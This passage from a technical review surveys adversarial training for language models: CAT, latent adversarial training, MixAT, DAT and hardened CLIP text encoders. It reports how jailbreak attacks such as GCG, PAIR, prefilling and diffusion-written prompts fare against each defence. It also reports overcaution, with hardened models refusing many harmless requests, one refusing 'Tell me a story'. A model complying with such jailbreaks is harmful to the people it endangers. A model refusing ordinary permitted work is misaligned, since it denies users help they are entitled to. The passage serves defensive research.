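Under weak attacks, the attention layer learns to pick out the signal much as it does in ordinary training. Stronger attacks, up to roughly the length of the signal, cancel the updates to the attention layer, so the attention weights stay almost equal and the ViT becomes a linear model that averages all the patches. It can still generalise, but it needs a stronger signal or more training examples. The guarantee that it generalises does not hold for attacks stronger than this.

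Attention probably does not become useless in full-size robust ViTs. In Debenedetti's tests with light augmentation, DeiT-S reached 37.9% robust accuracy, while PoolFormer, which has the same number of parameters but averages neighbouring patches instead of using attention, reached 34.7%. The two models differ in other ways too, so attention may not explain the gap.

### Moving the attack from words to embeddings

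A word can't be shifted by 4/255 as a pixel can, so the inner loop of adversarial training has no direct equivalent in text. GCG, the method that produced Zou's 2023 jailbreak strings, instead swaps tokens and tests hundreds of candidates in each round. In 2024, a defence called R2D2 put a shortened GCG search inside the training loop. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues calculated in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that even five rounds of this search required 2,565 forward passes per adversarial example.

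CAT, an alternative to R2D2, adds a small vector δ_i to the embedding of each token in the prompt and adjusts it in ten gradient steps. The altered embeddings usually don't match real words, but finding them takes only ten forward and ten backward passes. A full training run with R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes as one with CAT.

The loss also had to change. CAT minimises

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

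with a weight on each term, where δ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer to request x most likely. A classifier has one right label for each picture, so attack and training can pull the same loss in opposite directions. A chatbot has to refuse some requests and answer others. Without the last term, it could do well by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops that term and instead keeps the model close to its original version.

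The table shows attack success on 40 harmful requests. PAIR uses another language model to reword a request until it works. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers out of 10, and the last column comes from a small set of harmless requests.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
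| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly helped against attacks made of real text. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model the same way but without the perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. CAT protected much less against reworded prompts, probably because these can lie far outside the small region around the original embeddings.

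The group also found that common tests of knowledge overstated the R2D2 model's usefulness because they leave out the chat format. In chat, the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions. It had apparently learned to refuse requests in the commanding style of its training examples.

### Why it works, and how much usefulness it costs

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the input. They studied a transformer without a softmax that solves regression problems from N examples in its prompt. An attacker alters the last M examples, each by at most ρ. They proved that the resulting error is at most on the order of

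(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σ_i measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and ε is the size of the perturbations used in training. A larger ε makes this part of the bound smaller.

This only partly answers the question, because the proof doesn't cover swapping one word for another. The attacker in the theory also makes small continuous changes, but before the embedding step instead of after it.

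Fu and Wang's experiments are more informative about how much usefulness a model loses. They retrained six chat models with CAT and measured each model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its answers to those of Davinci003, an old OpenAI model. CAT cut GCG's success rate against Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but it also cut the model's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%. Qwen2.5-7B kept more of its usefulness. Its win rate fell from 91.1% to 77.1%, while GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%. The results evidently depend a lot on the model and the settings, since Xhonneux's version of Mistral had lost less than one point on MT-Bench.

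Their own method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty that evens out the σ_i. Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65.1% with ER-CAT, compared with 36.7% with CAT, though with slightly weaker protection. A Llama 3 model's win rate was lower with ER-CAT, at 29.7% compared with 45.7%. They also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, which could explain some of Vicuna's gain without the theory.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

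In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues moved the attack further into the model by perturbing its hidden vectors, a method researchers had already tried in vision models. They ran PGD on the residual stream at four evenly spaced layers, perturbing only the vectors at the prompt's token positions. They expected hidden layers to represent more abstract features, so that training there might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. Their attack aims for a particular harmful answer, whereas an earlier version by Stephen Casper and colleagues only pushed the model away from good answers.

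The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Prefilling means that the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

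Plain refusal training produced most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG with a ninth of the computation. The perturbations mattered most against PAIR. The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks added. R2D2 needed about 6,600 times as much computation as refusal training in the group's tests on Llama 2.

The group also used the method to weaken backdoors. Unlike Karayalçin's weight edit, it does not require knowing the trigger, though the group needed a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour.

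### Stronger tests

Average success rates for separate attacks can hide how easily a determined attacker gets through. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a request as broken if any attack in a varied set worked. By this measure, attackers broke 70% of requests on a Zephyr-7B model trained with CAT and 77.5% on the R2D2 version. The rates for two latent-trained versions were 52.5% and 97.5%. CAT and R2D2 also made the model less useful. The original Zephyr answered 98.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 50.8% after CAT and 33.6% after R2D2.

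MixAT first rewords a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. Training this way reduced the share of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded to 15%, and the model still answered 74% of harmless requests.

Within a year a new attack had beaten MixAT too. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might have come before. The results for 100 harmful behaviours on Llama 3 8B were:

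| Defence | GCG | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT, slightly modified | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT, with GCG examples | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% |

DAT, the group's own defence, trains on prompts written by a diffusion model and perturbs their embeddings as CAT does. Its lead over the other defences comes from its results against the attack that resembles its training data, but it did no better than the others against GCG. A new way of writing prompts might expose weaknesses in DAT, as diffusion-written prompts did in MixAT.

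Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods searched thoroughly around each training prompt but started from too few kinds of prompt, and their results support this. After training on prompts written by a diffusion model, without embedding perturbations, attacks that try many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. Those attacks never succeeded when training also included the perturbations.

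Other recent work improves the training step. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives harder adversarial examples more weight, but reweighting can't add kinds of prompt that are missing from the data. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a more efficient form of latent training, but tests it only on classifiers built from language models.

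### Hardening CLIP's text encoder

Robust CLIP protected only the image half of CLIP, so a few altered characters in a caption could still move the text embedding a long way. In *Robustness in Both Domains: CLIP Needs a Robust Text Encoder* (2025), Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues hardened the other half. With ψ₀ for the original text encoder and ψ for the new one, training minimises

max ‖ψ(t′) − ψ₀(t)‖²

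where t′ is the text t with a small number of characters changed. This is Robust CLIP's objective with characters in place of pixels.

Unlike CAT, the method searches real text. It tries a limited number of character edits and keeps those that move the embedding furthest. This is practical because the edits are small and a CLIP text encoder takes far less compute to run than a chatbot. The new encoder classified altered text more accurately and worked alongside the hardened image encoder. Image generators that used it also produced better pictures from altered prompts. Training against character edits does not obviously protect against a fully reworded sentence.

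### What made the port possible

Adversarial training for language models kept the nested objective, the gradient steps and the limit on perturbation size from image models. Researchers perturbed embeddings or hidden vectors instead of pixels, and replaced the single classification loss with separate terms for refusing and for staying useful. For CLIP's text encoder, by contrast, they kept the loss from the image side but returned to a discrete search.

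Adversarial training did not need the transformer to move from images to text, though the transformer may have made code and ideas easier to reuse. In 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, Takeru Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings while training an LSTM to classify text, but their aim was better accuracy on ordinary text. PGD works on any neural network that embeds words, because it requires only a continuous vector and a gradient.

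Adversarial training carried over to language models, but its protection carried over less well. Researchers usually test a robust image classifier with the same kind of change used in training, such as pixel shifts of up to 4/255. A jailbreak can be any text, and small changes to known prompts don't cover every wording. Image models fail in a similar way when changes exceed the limit used in training. XCiT-S12, trained at 4/255, had almost no accuracy at 16/255, the size of change that O-Attack used against commercial models.
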